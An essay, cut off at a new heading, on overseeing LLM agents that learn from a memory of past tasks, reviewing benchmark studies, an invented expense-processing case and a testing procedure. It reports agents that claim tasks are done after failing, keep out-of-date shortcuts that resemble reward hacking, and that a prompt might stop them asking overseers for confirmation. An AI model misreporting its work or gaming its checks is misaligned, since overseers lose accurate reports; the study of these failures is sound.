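# Human oversight of agents that learn from their own experience

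## How agents learn from experience and fail without warning

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as clicking a link, running a command or sending a message, and then responds to the results. By default the model does not change between tasks, so an agent can repeat a mistake it made the day before. A self-improving agent keeps records of its earlier tasks, or lessons drawn from them, and consults them in later ones. Overseeing such an agent means being able to find out what it has learned, notice when that is wrong, and correct it. This is hard because a wrong lesson rarely looks like a fault, since the agent keeps finishing its tasks and no error message appears.

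People have good reasons to build agents this way. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a debugging assistant that has no memory and retries a fix that crashed the software a few days before. The survey also cites a benchmark of tasks that depend on one another across sessions, where replacing an active memory system with only a long context window (the text a model can take in at once) cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%.

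### The learning loop

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, a preprint from Salesforce AI Research, set out the loop in a notation that fits most systems of this kind. The agent faces a stream of tasks Q = q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on, and keeps a memory bank M, a store of text that survives from one task to the next. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. A task qᵢ arrives.
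2. A search picks out the entries in M that seem relevant and places them in the model's context. (ReasoningBank, one of the two systems that Ye and colleagues tested, works this way; the other, Agent Workflow Memory, puts every entry in.)
3. The policy π, which is the language model choosing actions, takes one action after another until the task ends. The full record of what it observed and did is the trajectory, τᵢ.
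4. Something judges the outcome and returns a reward rᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 means a pass.
5. A memory-writing module C, itself a language model with its own instructions, reads the trajectory, and usually the reward, and updates M.

Du writes the reading of memory as a separate function, R. With hₜ for everything the agent has seen and done so far in the current task, the loop comes down to two lines:

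aₜ = π(hₜ, R(Mᵢ, qᵢ))

Mᵢ₊₁ = C(Mᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

The problem is that M appears in both lines. The agent's actions determine what C writes, which in turn shapes the agent's next actions. As Du puts it, "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream."

Two of the steps, C and the reward, are less reliable than the notation suggests. C adds entries, and in a well-designed system it also summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes. Each rewrite can lose a detail. Du gives the example of an instruction never to call the production database directly, which survives one round of summarising but is gone by the third. The reward is harder to determine in an ordinary office than in a benchmark, which comes with a program that checks the answer. The office may have only a form that went through, or a second language model's assessment of the work. Ye and colleagues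 found such model judges noisy enough that they gave C the benchmark's own results instead.

### Text, programs and weights

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a saved record as learning only when it is part of a cycle of updating and later use.

The simplest thing to reuse is text. ExpeL, an early system, extracts insights from past tasks, and Reflexion stores the model's written criticisms of its own attempts. An agent can also accumulate programs. Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, verifies each routine and saves it as runnable code with a description, then calls it later instead of working it out again. The model itself can also change. In SEAL, the model generates its own training material, and training on it alters the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine how the model responds. *ENGRAM* (2026) sorts systems by whether they update the weights,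 the external store or both, and *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) draws much the same distinction. The choice between text and code gets less attention; according to *Metis* (2026), existing agents have it set in advance.

How easily an overseer can check what an agent has learned depends on whether it is stored as text, programs or changed weights. Anyone who knows the work can read a sentence and object to it. A program takes more skill to read, but it can be run on test cases. Changed weights contain no entry that a person could find or delete. The evidence on oversight discussed below comes mainly from agents that accumulate text or programs while their weights stay fixed, and it would be a mistake to apply it to retrained models without more work.

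### Silent and visible failure

A visible failure produces an error, a failed check or an obviously wrong result, while a silent failure gives the people responsible for the system no usable signal. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure that serves language models, distinguishes "loud" failures, which produce crashes, timeouts and error codes, from silent ones, which return a success code and pass every standard health check but still fail at the task. Silent failures are also undercounted, because issue trackers mostly record the failures that alarms catch.

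Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied silent failures in one personal-assistant agent in continuous use, and sorted 22 incidents into five classes by mechanism. In all of them, an error signal existed somewhere but never reached a human in a form they could act on. In one incident, an error page got into the text a language model was summarising, and the model produced a confident industry analysis of a platform crisis that had not happened. Wu calls this "fail-plausible". The study is a preprint about a single system with a single operator, who classified the incidents together with an AI collaborator, so it can show that such failures happen but not how common they are elsewhere.

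In Wu's pattern, a signal is produced but lost on the way. An agent acting on a wrong lesson may produce no signal at all, because every click works, every form goes through, and the software has no error to report.

The idea behind this is older than language-model agents. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, used incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud to describe "differential observability", where the party affected by a fault notices it but the party responsible for detecting it does not. In their model, an application uses a system that contains an observer, which gathers evidence of the system's health, and a reactor, which makes repairs. Gray failure occurs when at least one application finds the system unhealthy but the observer finds it healthy, so the reactor is not called. In one case, virtual machines had lost most of their network connection, but the detector relied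 on a regular "heartbeat" signal that travelled by an internal route and bypassed the broken network. The detector kept reporting the machines as healthy until a customer complained.

Huang and colleagues' scheme carries over well to agents if the agent's user takes the place of the application and the success check or dashboard takes the place of the observer. Its one gap is that it relies on someone noticing a problem. When neither the application nor the observer sees one, the scheme counts no failure, or at most a minor latent one that the system is still suppressing. A wrong lesson can do a good deal of harm that neither the user nor the check notices.

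### One wrong lesson in five tasks

In an invented example, a company has an agent process expense claims and supplier invoices. Company policy requires converting expenses at the official exchange rate for the day of the expense, but nobody has put this in the agent's instructions.

The first task is a hotel bill of 400 Swiss francs. The exchange-rate page does not load, so the agent takes a rate of 1.04 from an older claim and enters 416 euros. The day's rate of 1.05 would have given 420. The form accepts the figure, the reward is 1, and C writes an entry: if the exchange-rate page does not load, take the rate from a recent claim.

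The second task is another claim in francs, and the search retrieves the entry. The rate page is working again, but the agent takes the rate straight from the old claim. The form accepts this too. C then merges what it has into a broader rule that drops the original condition: for foreign currency, take the rate from a recent claim, which is quicker.

Next, the agent handles a train ticket in euros. The entry doesn't affect the result, which is correct. Anyone who spot-checked the agent that day would have found good work.

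The fourth claim is for 20,000 Turkish lira, and the rate in the most recent lira claim is months old. The agent pays 500 euros, but the day's rate would have given 440. The employee does not complain, and C records another success for the method.

The fifth task is to pay a supplier's invoice, not an expense claim. The invoice is for 30,000 dollars, payable in euros at the day's rate. The agent uses an old rate of 0.88 and pays 26,400 euros, but the day's rate is 0.92 and the company owed 27,600. Three weeks later the supplier writes to ask for the missing 1,200 euros. That letter is the first sign of trouble, and nothing in it points to the memory bank. The dashboard shows five tasks and five successes. By Huang and colleagues' definition, the gray failure starts only when the supplier notices, though the amounts were already wrong in three earlier tasks.

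Real agents have recorded similar lessons. Ye and colleagues examined the memory that ReasoningBank built up on WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks. When the map website there did not load in time, the agent sometimes estimated distances with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest path between two points on a sphere and ignores roads. Some of the estimates happened to be right, so the method was saved to memory and retrieved in later tasks. The researchers describe such memories as "contagious". Whether the method appeared at all seemed to be a matter of chance, but the earlier it appeared, the more often the agent went on to use it, partly because more tasks remained. The verdicts came from the benchmark itself, so the bad method was saved because it had produced correct answers, not because a noisy model judge had made a mistake.

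Other entries recommended using APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another, but the agent had only a browser and nobody had told C so. Others advised asking the user for confirmation. That would be sensible in most offices, but the benchmark had no user, and an agent following the advice could issue "wait" actions until its time ran out. Ye and colleagues attribute these entries to underspecification, which means that missing information about the task or its environment leaves several readings open. The exchange-rate entry has the same cause. A lesson may also be right when the agent writes it and wrong some months later, so *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) tests, among other things, how agents adapt when a once-useful rule goes out of date.

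### Four points at which a person can step in

A person can break the loop before an entry is written, before the agent uses it, during a task, or afterwards. The office agent gives some idea of the downsides of each intervention point.

Before an entry is saved to memory, a person can review and reject it, or set a rule that rejects it. The first exchange-rate entry would probably have got through, because it reads like common sense and only a reviewer who knew the policy on rates would have objected. How much influence a person has also depends on what controls the memory, which Du considers perhaps the most consequential and least discussed part of the design. Fixed rules are predictable and easy to debug but ignore context. The alternatives are to let the model decide when to store something or to train it to decide, and both make it harder for an overseer to predict what will be stored.

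Before an entry is used, the check shifts from whether it is true to whether it fits the task at hand. If a person or an automated check reviews the search results at this point, an entry learned from expense claims would stand out when it is about to be applied to a supplier's invoice.

During the task, the company could require approval for large payments. The approver would see an invoice for 30,000 dollars and a transfer of 26,400 euros. These would look fine unless the screen also showed where the exchange rate came from.

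Afterwards, the company can pay the difference and delete the entry. But C built the broader entry from the narrower one, so deleting either one leaves the other in use. Three old claims also need correcting. To find all this, the company needs provenance, a record of where each entry came from and which later entries derive from it.

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, uses psychology to draw a similar map. Human memory of events involves encoding, storage and retrieval, and an artificial version would offer many points for intervention. DeChant's four principles are that users should be able to read an agent's memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system, and that the agent should not be able to edit them. A plain-text bank can meet the first three fairly easily. The ban on editing conflicts with the learning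 loop, in which C rewrites M after every task. But DeChant is referring to records of events rather than lessons, so one solution would be to lock the trajectories and leave the lessons open to revision. The locked records could also help people monitor and explain what an agent did, a benefit DeChant sees in memory even though it adds risks such as deception.

A deployed agent runs only once. A company cannot take back three months of claims and start again from an empty memory, as a laboratory can with an experiment. Ye and colleagues give this as a reason to build interfaces that let people intervene before the agent fails. They also regard memories that nobody has validated as hypotheses, however the agent treats them.

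### What Silver and Sutton expect

Two researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error from rewards, expect people to have fewer chances to step in. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human-written data is running out as a source of progress and that agents will come to learn mostly from their own interactions with the world. In a footnote, they allow this learning to happen either in the weights or in the model's context, so their argument includes agents with a memory bank. Their leading example, however, is the mathematics system AlphaProof, which learned through reinforcement learning against a formal proving system. That system rejects invalid proofs, a kind of check that no expense form provides.

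They write that agents acting on their own over long periods in pursuit of long-term goals will "by default" leave "fewer opportunities for humans to intervene". They attribute this to long, autonomous operation. Learning from experience does not by itself remove an intervention point, and a designer can put some back. They also write that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret. Both statements are forecasts, and the essay offers no measurements for them.

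Silver and Sutton also claim three safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change, and could recognise that its behaviour is causing people concern or distress and change it. Its reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, can also change in response to signs of human concern, so people can often correct a badly chosen goal step by step. Both kinds of correction depend on somebody being concerned. The employee who received 60 euros too much gave the office agent no sign of concern, and the supplier gave none for three weeks.

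"The Era of Experience" concedes that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", meaning a match between what a system pursues and what people want from it. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, thinks this concedes far too little. He reads the essay as treating the problem of getting powerful agents to follow human commands or care about human welfare as straightforward and solved in outline, and he strenuously disagrees. The essay is more guarded than that, since it describes its method as one possible approach and calls for further research, but it does not show that the method works.

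The remaining benefit is that learning from physical experience takes time, since a new drug, for example, still needs its trials. Silver and Sutton suggest that this may act as a natural brake on self-improvement. That may be true for drugs, but an agent that fills in forms can act and learn from the results dozens of times a day, and it can apply a wrong lesson each time before the first complaint arrives.

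## Testing a learning agent before deployment

A company should check an agent for wrong lessons before deploying it, but the usual test helps little. Researchers tend to run an agent through a benchmark once, in the benchmark's own order, and report the share of tasks it passed. When Ye and colleagues reran two well-known methods several times each and in different task orders, they could not reproduce most of the improvement that earlier papers had reported.

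### Two ways of writing memory

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that stores routines from its successful tasks. After each success, a language model reads the trajectory and writes at most one workflow, which is a short description of a sub-task followed by two to five steps. Placeholders replace details such as product names so that the workflow can be used in other tasks, and the system drops duplicates. The agent learned to find a place by its name, then used that workflow to build another for finding a zip code. With GPT-4, it passed 35.5% of the tasks in WebArena, while a comparable agent without workflows passed 15.0%.

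Some of that gain came from near-duplicate tasks. Many WebArena tasks share a template, so a workflow learned on one could largely solve the others. Wang and colleagues tested this by keeping only one task per template. The agent with workflows then passed 33.2% of tasks and the comparable agent without them passed 20.5%, which reduced the advantage from 20.5 points to 12.7.

ReasoningBank (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores advice drawn from an agent's failures as well as its successes. Its memory writer extracts a few entries from each task, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a little more text. The system had no answer key, so a language model judged whether each task had succeeded. The paper reports gains on WebArena of 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 points with three different models.

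Earlier results suggested that such gains might not hold everywhere. In Ouyang and colleagues' own comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 40.8% of the WebArena tasks with Agent Workflow Memory, slightly fewer than the 41.7% it passed without memory. In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) gave agents a continuous stream of question-answering and tool-use tasks. With the same model, agents averaged 0.48 using Agent Workflow Memory and 0.54 without memory. Two memory methods that the researchers developed themselves averaged 0.58 and 0.59, so the result is evidence against one design rather than against memory in general.

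### Three benchmarks and a stronger agent

Ye and colleagues used three sets of web-browsing tasks. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, the shop's administration pages, the code-hosting site GitLab, a Reddit forum and a map. A few of these tasks span several sites. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that require the agent to understand images. SCUBA's tasks take place in customer-management software, and 267 of them were still usable after the website changed.

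GPT-5-mini acted as the agent and wrote the memory. The researchers did three complete runs in each setting. On WebArena and VisualWebArena, they then repeated the experiment with the tasks in two random orders.

Even without memory, their agent passed 55.3% of the 684 WebArena tasks that Ouyang and colleagues had used. That earlier study reported 53.9% for an older model with memory. A better agent leaves less for memory to improve, which probably explains some of the disappointing results that follow.

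### Variation between runs

Agents score differently when they repeat the same test. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs were 4.4 percentage points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. On the map tasks, the gap was 2.8 points without memory and 8.3 with ReasoningBank. ReasoningBank's widest gap, 10.4 points, was on the tasks that span several sites. There are only 48 of those, so the gap amounts to five tasks, compared with one for the agent without memory.

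Across two methods and twelve groups of tasks, the standard deviation between runs rose in 17 of 24 cases, and in 11 of those it rose by more than half. Ten of the 17 increases occurred with ReasoningBank and seven with Agent Workflow Memory. Variation probably rose because each run writes its own memory. If a page fails to load near the start of one run, that run stores an entry that the others don't have, and later tasks build on the difference.

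These figures are rough because three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. The 24 cases are also not independent, since both methods share the same baselines. The largest increase, 600%, is on SCUBA's administration tasks, where the three runs without memory happened to score within one task of each other. Three further runs on WebArena did support the finding, with ReasoningBank still varying more than the baseline in five of six groups. The support from other models is weaker. ReasoningBank raised the standard deviation in seven of twelve comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and only five of twelve with Gemini-2.5-Pro.

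Memory seems to make GPT-5-mini less predictable, and may or may not do the same to other models. It is much clearer that one run is too few, with or without memory. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that, across 60,000 trajectories collected from coding agents, a single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. Some learning loops are steadier than ReasoningBank. In *RRSI* (2026), an agent system improves the software around its model. Scores from two complete self-improvement runs differed by no more than 1.8 points on any set of test tasks, although two runs are not many.

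The average gains were small compared with this noise. In the default order, ReasoningBank raised the WebArena score from 54.8% to 56.3%. The p-value was 0.23, meaning that if memory made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about 23% of such experiments. With six runs, the gain was 1.4 points and p fell to 0.07, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. Agent Workflow Memory lowered the score by 0.7 points on WebArena and 1.7 on SCUBA. Synapse, an older and simpler method that shows the agent past trajectories as examples, had the best result on SCUBA, scoring 33.2% compared with 29.7% without memory.

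### Shuffled tasks

The default task order turned out to be a kind of curriculum. In two of the three task sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory passed about 75% of the early tasks but fewer than 40% of those numbered above 150. Ye and colleagues suggest that the benchmark writers wrote simple tasks first and harder ones later. An agent working through the tasks in order can collect sound lessons from the easy ones before it needs them for the harder ones.

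The table gives average pass rates in per cent. The study reports one no-memory score per benchmark.

| Benchmark and method | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, no memory | 54.8 | – | – |
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, no memory | 54.9 | – | – |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
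| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |

In the study's headline result, ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain on WebArena became a 4.5-point loss, averaged over the two shuffles, when the tasks arrived in random order. On VisualWebArena, the same method did slightly better with shuffled tasks than in the default order. Within WebArena, the effect varied by site. In the first shuffle, the GitLab score fell from 53.9% without memory to 45.7% with it, but the Reddit score rose from 69.5% to 72.6%. With GPT-OSS-120B, the overall score dropped from 40.6% to 37.0%, and with Gemini-2.5-Pro it dropped by only about one point.

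It is unclear why the order of tasks matters so much. An agent that meets hard tasks first may fill its memory with lessons from failures and then keep retrieving them. But Agent Workflow Memory writes nothing after a failure, and it lost slightly more than ReasoningBank did.

The experiment also lacks a control, because there is no separate score for an agent without memory on the shuffled orders. If tasks leave changes behind on the websites, such as a new purchase or a closed ticket, task order could affect even an agent without memory. The effect is probably small. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) studied a system that saves time by predicting what comes next in an agent's task. Without memory, reordering the tasks changed the system's accuracy by less than one point on five of six benchmarks and by 1.6 points on the other. With memory, the differences reached 4.4 points, though memory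 still helped in every order.

Not every learning agent depends on the order of its tasks. In *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026), an agent trained its own weights on its successes in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. It scored 78.3% in the default order and 78.7% and 78.2% in two shuffled orders. But training weights is a different kind of learning from keeping a text memory, and ALFWorld is an easier setting, so the result offers little reassurance to a company whose agent uses a text memory.

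### What the researchers found in the memory

To look for causes, Ye and colleagues read some of ReasoningBank's entries by hand. The unusable advice about APIs and confirmation was common. The phrase "user confirmation" alone appeared 26 times in three runs of WebArena and 22 times in three runs of VisualWebArena. ReasoningBank's instructions to its memory writer partly explain this. They require insights that generalise and rule out any mention of specific websites or queries, but they don't describe what the agent can and cannot do. A language model following them will tend to write advice that is true in most settings.

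The Haversine estimates show how such a lesson starts. One task was to check whether a driver could get from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The map site failed to show a route, so the agent took the coordinates from the page address, calculated a straight-line distance of 21.7 kilometres, multiplied it by 1.3 to allow for roads, and answered yes. The answer key required only the word "yes". The method was sensible for this question, since the drive would take well under an hour on any reasonable assumption. But the resulting entry recommends the same calculation as a reliable fallback whenever live routing is unavailable, including for tasks that require the exact distance. Ye and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, where a system earns a good score in a way its designers did not intend.

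In other cases the task itself was unclear. In one, a user of the shopping site said he grinds his teeth and asked the agent to show him something that could help. The benchmark's correct answer was the page for a mouth guard. The agent gave medical advice instead and failed. It then saved a lesson about collecting a patient's details before offering medical guidance, which would be good advice in a clinic but didn't suit a shopping site.

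The benchmark sometimes marked correct answers as wrong. When asked how much a customer had spent on a certain day, the agent correctly answered $0.00, but the checking program expected "0" and counted the answer as a failure. The memory writer then had to explain a failure that had not happened, and it produced a lesson about looking for purchases made under other accounts or as a guest. An office would produce many more false verdicts than this benchmark did, and a memory writer that must draw a lesson from every failure will find a reason for each one.

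Ye and colleagues had too many entries to read them all, and they do not estimate how many were wrong. They also did not rerun the tasks without the bad entries, which would have shown how much harm those entries did. The hand inspection therefore shows that wrong lessons occur and the agent retrieves them, but not that they caused the lower scores.

### Adding the missing information

The researchers addressed the cause indirectly, by giving the memory writer more information. They added the scoring rubric and its result, to show what the task had actually required, and error messages from the web pages, such as those from a failed attempt to type in a text box. They also rewrote the writer's instructions to request practical knowledge of how a site works and to rule out APIs, outside websites and requests for human confirmation. The agent itself had no access to any of this while it was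 working.

Each addition helped a little. Together, the three raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points, to about 51.8%, in the second. The default-order score stayed about the same. Both shuffled scores were still below the 54.8% the agent scored without memory.

Ye and colleagues say that the additions closed 31% of the loss, but they do not explain the calculation. Measured from the no-memory score, the gains recover 58% of the loss in one shuffled order and 27% in the other. Measured from ReasoningBank's own score in the default order, they recover about a third overall, which may be the source of the 31% figure. Much of the loss remains by any of these measures.

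The result also somewhat overstates what a company should expect, because a rubric is a kind of answer key and most office work has none. The researchers wrote the new instructions after reading wrong lessons from WebArena and then tested them on WebArena, so other software might benefit less. The rule against asking for confirmation suits a benchmark with no user, but a company that copied the improved prompt would discourage the agent from checking with the people who are supposed to oversee it, which would remove one of the company's intervention points.

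### A test procedure

Ye and colleagues recommend doing several runs, randomizing the task order, and piloting on clear tasks before a harder test on unclear ones. A company could test its own agent this way, adding a no-memory baseline and a few controls from other studies.

Testing should first establish whether the agent performs better with memory than without it. *EvoMemBench* (2026) found that memory helped with difficult tasks and could hurt with easy ones. On its easy questions, the model alone scored 52.1% and the best memory method scored 50.0%. On the hardest, the model alone scored zero and the best method scored 13.0%. A company whose agent does mostly routine work should therefore test the effect of memory on routine and difficult tasks separately, because gains on difficult tasks can offset losses on routine ones in an average score.

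A comparison with the no-memory agent can show that memory helped, but not which part of the system was responsible. A memory system adds instructions and search software to the agent, and these can change the score before it has learned anything. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) deals with this by also testing the full system with its initial, neutral memory. The designers of *Beyond Endpoint Performance* stop the agent at intervals, freeze a copy of its memory, and try the copy on tasks that the agent will never learn from. They calculate two differences:

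gain from learning = score of the learning agent − score of an agent that never learned

effect of the memory = score with the memory − score of the same agent with the memory switched off

If the learning agent does better but switching off its memory makes no difference, something other than its lessons caused the improvement. The result also depends on which tasks the tester holds back. In this benchmark, which simulates market trading, a method called SkillOpt beat the baseline by 0.763 on new episodes that resembled its experience but fell 0.273 below it when the conditions changed. Neither control can identify which memory entry hurt performance. To find it, a tester would have to remove entries one at a time or test each lesson before the agent stores it.

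Then the company should repeat the test. How often depends on how small a difference it cares about. If s is the standard deviation of the scores from run to run and d is the difference it wants to detect, a common rule of thumb puts the number of runs needed on each side at

n ≈ 16 s² / d²

for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. With s at 2 points, as it was for the agent without memory on the GitLab tasks, and d at 1.5, that makes about 28 runs with memory and 28 without. Ye and colleagues paid about $25 for a run over all of WebArena, so 56 runs would cost $1,400. An office would find it harder, because it needs a copy of its systems that it can reset 56 times. Fewer runs will still expose a large loss, and most companies would probably settle for that.

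Repeating a test also gives some idea of how badly a run can go. When Ye and colleagues went from three runs to six, the gap between ReasoningBank's best and worst scores on the shopping tasks grew from 3.2 points to 8.0. More runs can widen this gap but not narrow it, so a tester should treat the worst result so far as a lower limit on the possible damage. More runs also can't make up for a poor choice of tasks. In *RRSI*, the choice of test tasks added more uncertainty to the score than the difference between the two runs did.

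Shuffling the test tasks shows whether the agent needs to start with easy ones to do well. The tester should also shuffle them for the version of the agent without memory, in case the tasks interfere with one another. But two random orders are a tiny sample, and real work does not arrive in random order. An accounts office, for example, gets routine claims throughout the quarter and difficult ones at the end. If the company has a log of past requests, it should also replay them in their original order.

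The task sequence also needs to be long enough to show whether performance eventually declines. *Hippo* (2026) reports that the memory methods it used for comparison improved at first as the memory grew, but later performed worse than the agent with no memory. One problem it identifies is that the agent repeatedly retrieves flawed lessons. A test that stops after fifty tasks might end near peak performance, before the decline.

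Lastly, the tester can make some tasks unclear on purpose. For the office agent in the earlier example, the tester could leave out the policy on exchange rates, take the rate page offline for two claims, and then restore it. The tester would then check what the agent had written and whether it used an old rate once the page was working again. It would also be useful to include a few false verdicts, since Ye and colleagues gave their memory writer mostly correct ones. This is the only step that directly tests for wrong lessons, but it has not been properly tried. Ye and colleagues added information for the memory writer and did not vary the clarity of the tasks. They suggest that unclear tasks can give an estimate of worst-case performance, which seems optimistic. A tester can only leave out information that he knows the agent needs, and somebody who had thought of exchange rates would probably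 have put the policy in the instructions.

### From unforeseeable failure to human oversight

Ye and colleagues call for interfaces that let people step in early, partly because a deployment runs only once. They also argue that nobody can fully foresee what a task or an environment leaves unspecified. Their argument assumes, without stating it explicitly, that a person who looked at the agent's memory would recognise a wrong lesson in time, and that the agent's learning is worth the effort of overseeing it.

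The claim that nobody could have foreseen the agent's wrong lessons is only partly true. It's hard to imagine anyone predicting the Haversine formula, but an engineer who had listed what the agent could do in its environment would have ruled out APIs and confirmation requests from the start. Nobody in the study tried to predict the wrong lessons beforehand. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the claim some support from another field, describing clinical AI systems that got worse as they tried to improve themselves. It reports that the decline did not show up in standard metrics and that the intuitive remedies were the wrong ones.

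People can prevent a wrong lesson once they have seen it. The new instructions did this for API use, and a company could keep adding to its instructions in the same way. Testing before deployment is still useful, because a company that first sees the wrong lesson in a supplier's complaint has already paid the wrong amount. Most of the loss also remained after the researchers had dealt with the lessons they knew about, but this is a weaker reason to test, because nobody knows what caused the rest. It may come from wrong lessons that the researchers missed, or from something else, such as true but irrelevant entries that distract the agent.

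Having only a single run matters more for the agent's actions, such as a payment that may be hard to reverse, than for its memory. A text memory is easy to copy, so a company can save it every night, try the copy on test tasks, and go back to last week's version if something looks wrong. A firm that runs the same agent in twenty offices also gets roughly twenty runs, and can warn the other offices when one run goes wrong.

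The claim that people would recognise wrong lessons has the least evidence. The study tested no interface and had no participants. The closest evidence is the researchers' own reading, under favourable conditions. They knew the benchmark, had the correct answers and full trajectories, and were not trying to approve anything before the next task started. They found wrong lessons, but there was far too much text to review in full, and after they corrected what they had found, the agent still did worse than one with no memory. An office manager scrolling through a list of entries may well do no better. Separate experiments are needed to test whether people catch bad entries when they review an agent's memory.

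The shuffled WebArena results suggest that an agent's learning is sometimes not worth overseeing. Switching the memory off would have beaten every fix that Ye and colleagues tried, and it would have cost nothing. Oversight makes sense where memory helps, as it seems to on harder tasks. Even there, a company could let the agent learn during testing, freeze the memory bank, and have someone who knows the work read it once before deployment. The agent then wouldn't learn of later policy changes, but the reader would have a fixed number of entries to check.

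## Checking what success has taught the agent

If people review an agent's memory bank once and then freeze it, the agent can't add new wrong lessons, but a software update can still make old entries wrong. An agent that keeps learning from highly rated work can also learn wrong lessons, because people sometimes give good ratings to bad work. A record of successes doesn't reveal either problem, since every entry comes from a task that went well by the measure used.

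### When the software changes

In the preprint *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's tools change without warning. They built a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in a single detail. For example, one version of the calendar lists the people at a meeting under "attendees" and the other under "guests". Other pairs swap an end time for a duration, rename the priority levels, or reverse a scale so that 1 means the lowest priority instead of the highest.

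The services return no error when an agent uses the wrong version's format. If a calendar expects "guests" and the agent sends "attendees", the calendar replies as if the request were correct, then stores a meeting with nobody invited. Real software can behave this way too. In tests the researchers cite, four of five production services ignored a field they did not recognise. The agent can find out about the change in two ways, by searching the current documentation or by reading back what the service has stored.

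In each trial, the agent first completed one task correctly and then received another of the same kind in the same conversation. Between the two tasks, the service stayed the same for some agents and switched versions for others. A comparison group with no experience did only the second task. The six models were Qwen3.8-Flash, MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inkling and Muse-Glimmer-30B, and the whole study included more than 12,000 trials. The table gives the percentage of second tasks in which the service ended up storing what the user had asked for.

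| Where the agent could learn of the change | No experience | Current experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| New field or value, in the documentation only | 100 | 100 | 26 |
| New field or value, also in the tool's definition | 100 | 100 | 49 |
| New meaning of a number, in the documentation only | 88 | 100 | 42 |
| New meaning of a number, explained nowhere | 63 | 100 | 23 |

Agents with out-of-date experience did worse than beginners in every row. In the second row, the agents could see the new field's name in the definition, but about half still used the old field and failed. In the last row, the documentation gave the priorities as 1 to 4 but not which end was highest, so beginners had to guess. Agents that had learned the answer in their first task always succeeded if it still held, but after a switch they all started by using the old meaning.

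Users would have noticed almost none of this, because the agent reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation and in 405 of 438 with incomplete documentation.

The failures happened because experienced agents stopped looking things up. When only the documentation gave the field names, beginners searched it in every trial, while experienced agents searched it in at most 6% of trials, whether or not their experience was current. One agent noticed that the tool's definition no longer listed a field called duration_minutes but used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." More practice made the problem worse. Success after a switch fell from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten. A long run of good work is therefore not a reason to check these agents less often, as it normally would be with an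 employee.

Most of the trials kept the earlier task in the conversation, which is not how a memory bank works. Out-of-date experience did less harm when agents carried it into a new session. Compared with current experience, it lowered results by 53 points when it stayed in the conversation, 30 with a saved script, 27 with a memory file and 20 when the agent retrieved only the most relevant notes.

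### Telling the agent to check its result

Announcing the change with a version number and an update notice raised success only from 46% to 50%. A standing instruction to read the documentation before changing anything lowered success to 29%, because agents followed it in the first task but not in the second. Putting the same instruction at the end of the second request raised success to 99% when the documentation explained the change. When the documentation did not explain it, success was 25%, compared with 23% without the instruction.

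Telling the agent to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation. This took 6.5 and 10.6 model calls per task, respectively, while an agent with current experience needed about three. Having the service itself return what it has stored provided some of the benefit with fewer calls, bringing success to 79%. In most of the remaining failures, the agent had received the wrong result but did nothing about it.

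The agents usually still made the old call first and repaired it afterwards. That is fine for a calendar entry, but too late for a payment or an email that has already gone out. The check also works only if the agent can understand the result. These services used plain words such as "Highest" or "Tuesday" to show what they had stored, but much office software does not do this.

The percentages are unlikely to carry over to an office. The services were artificial, each changed in only one way, and the tasks were short. Real updates tend to change several things at once, and some of those changes produce errors that would alert the agent. All six models ran in the same bare program, without the planning or checking steps that commercial products may add. Results also varied widely between models. When the tool definition or the documentation gave the answer, Qwen3.8-Flash read back every result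 without prompting and always succeeded after a switch, whereas MiniMax-M3 never read back a result without prompting and succeeded 5% of the time.

In one side experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own first task with a hand-written one that included a step for checking the result. The success rate after a switch rose from 46% to 88%, because the agents copied the check along with everything else. A company that tests its agent with clean, invented histories may therefore miss the problem.

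### When good ratings teach the wrong lesson

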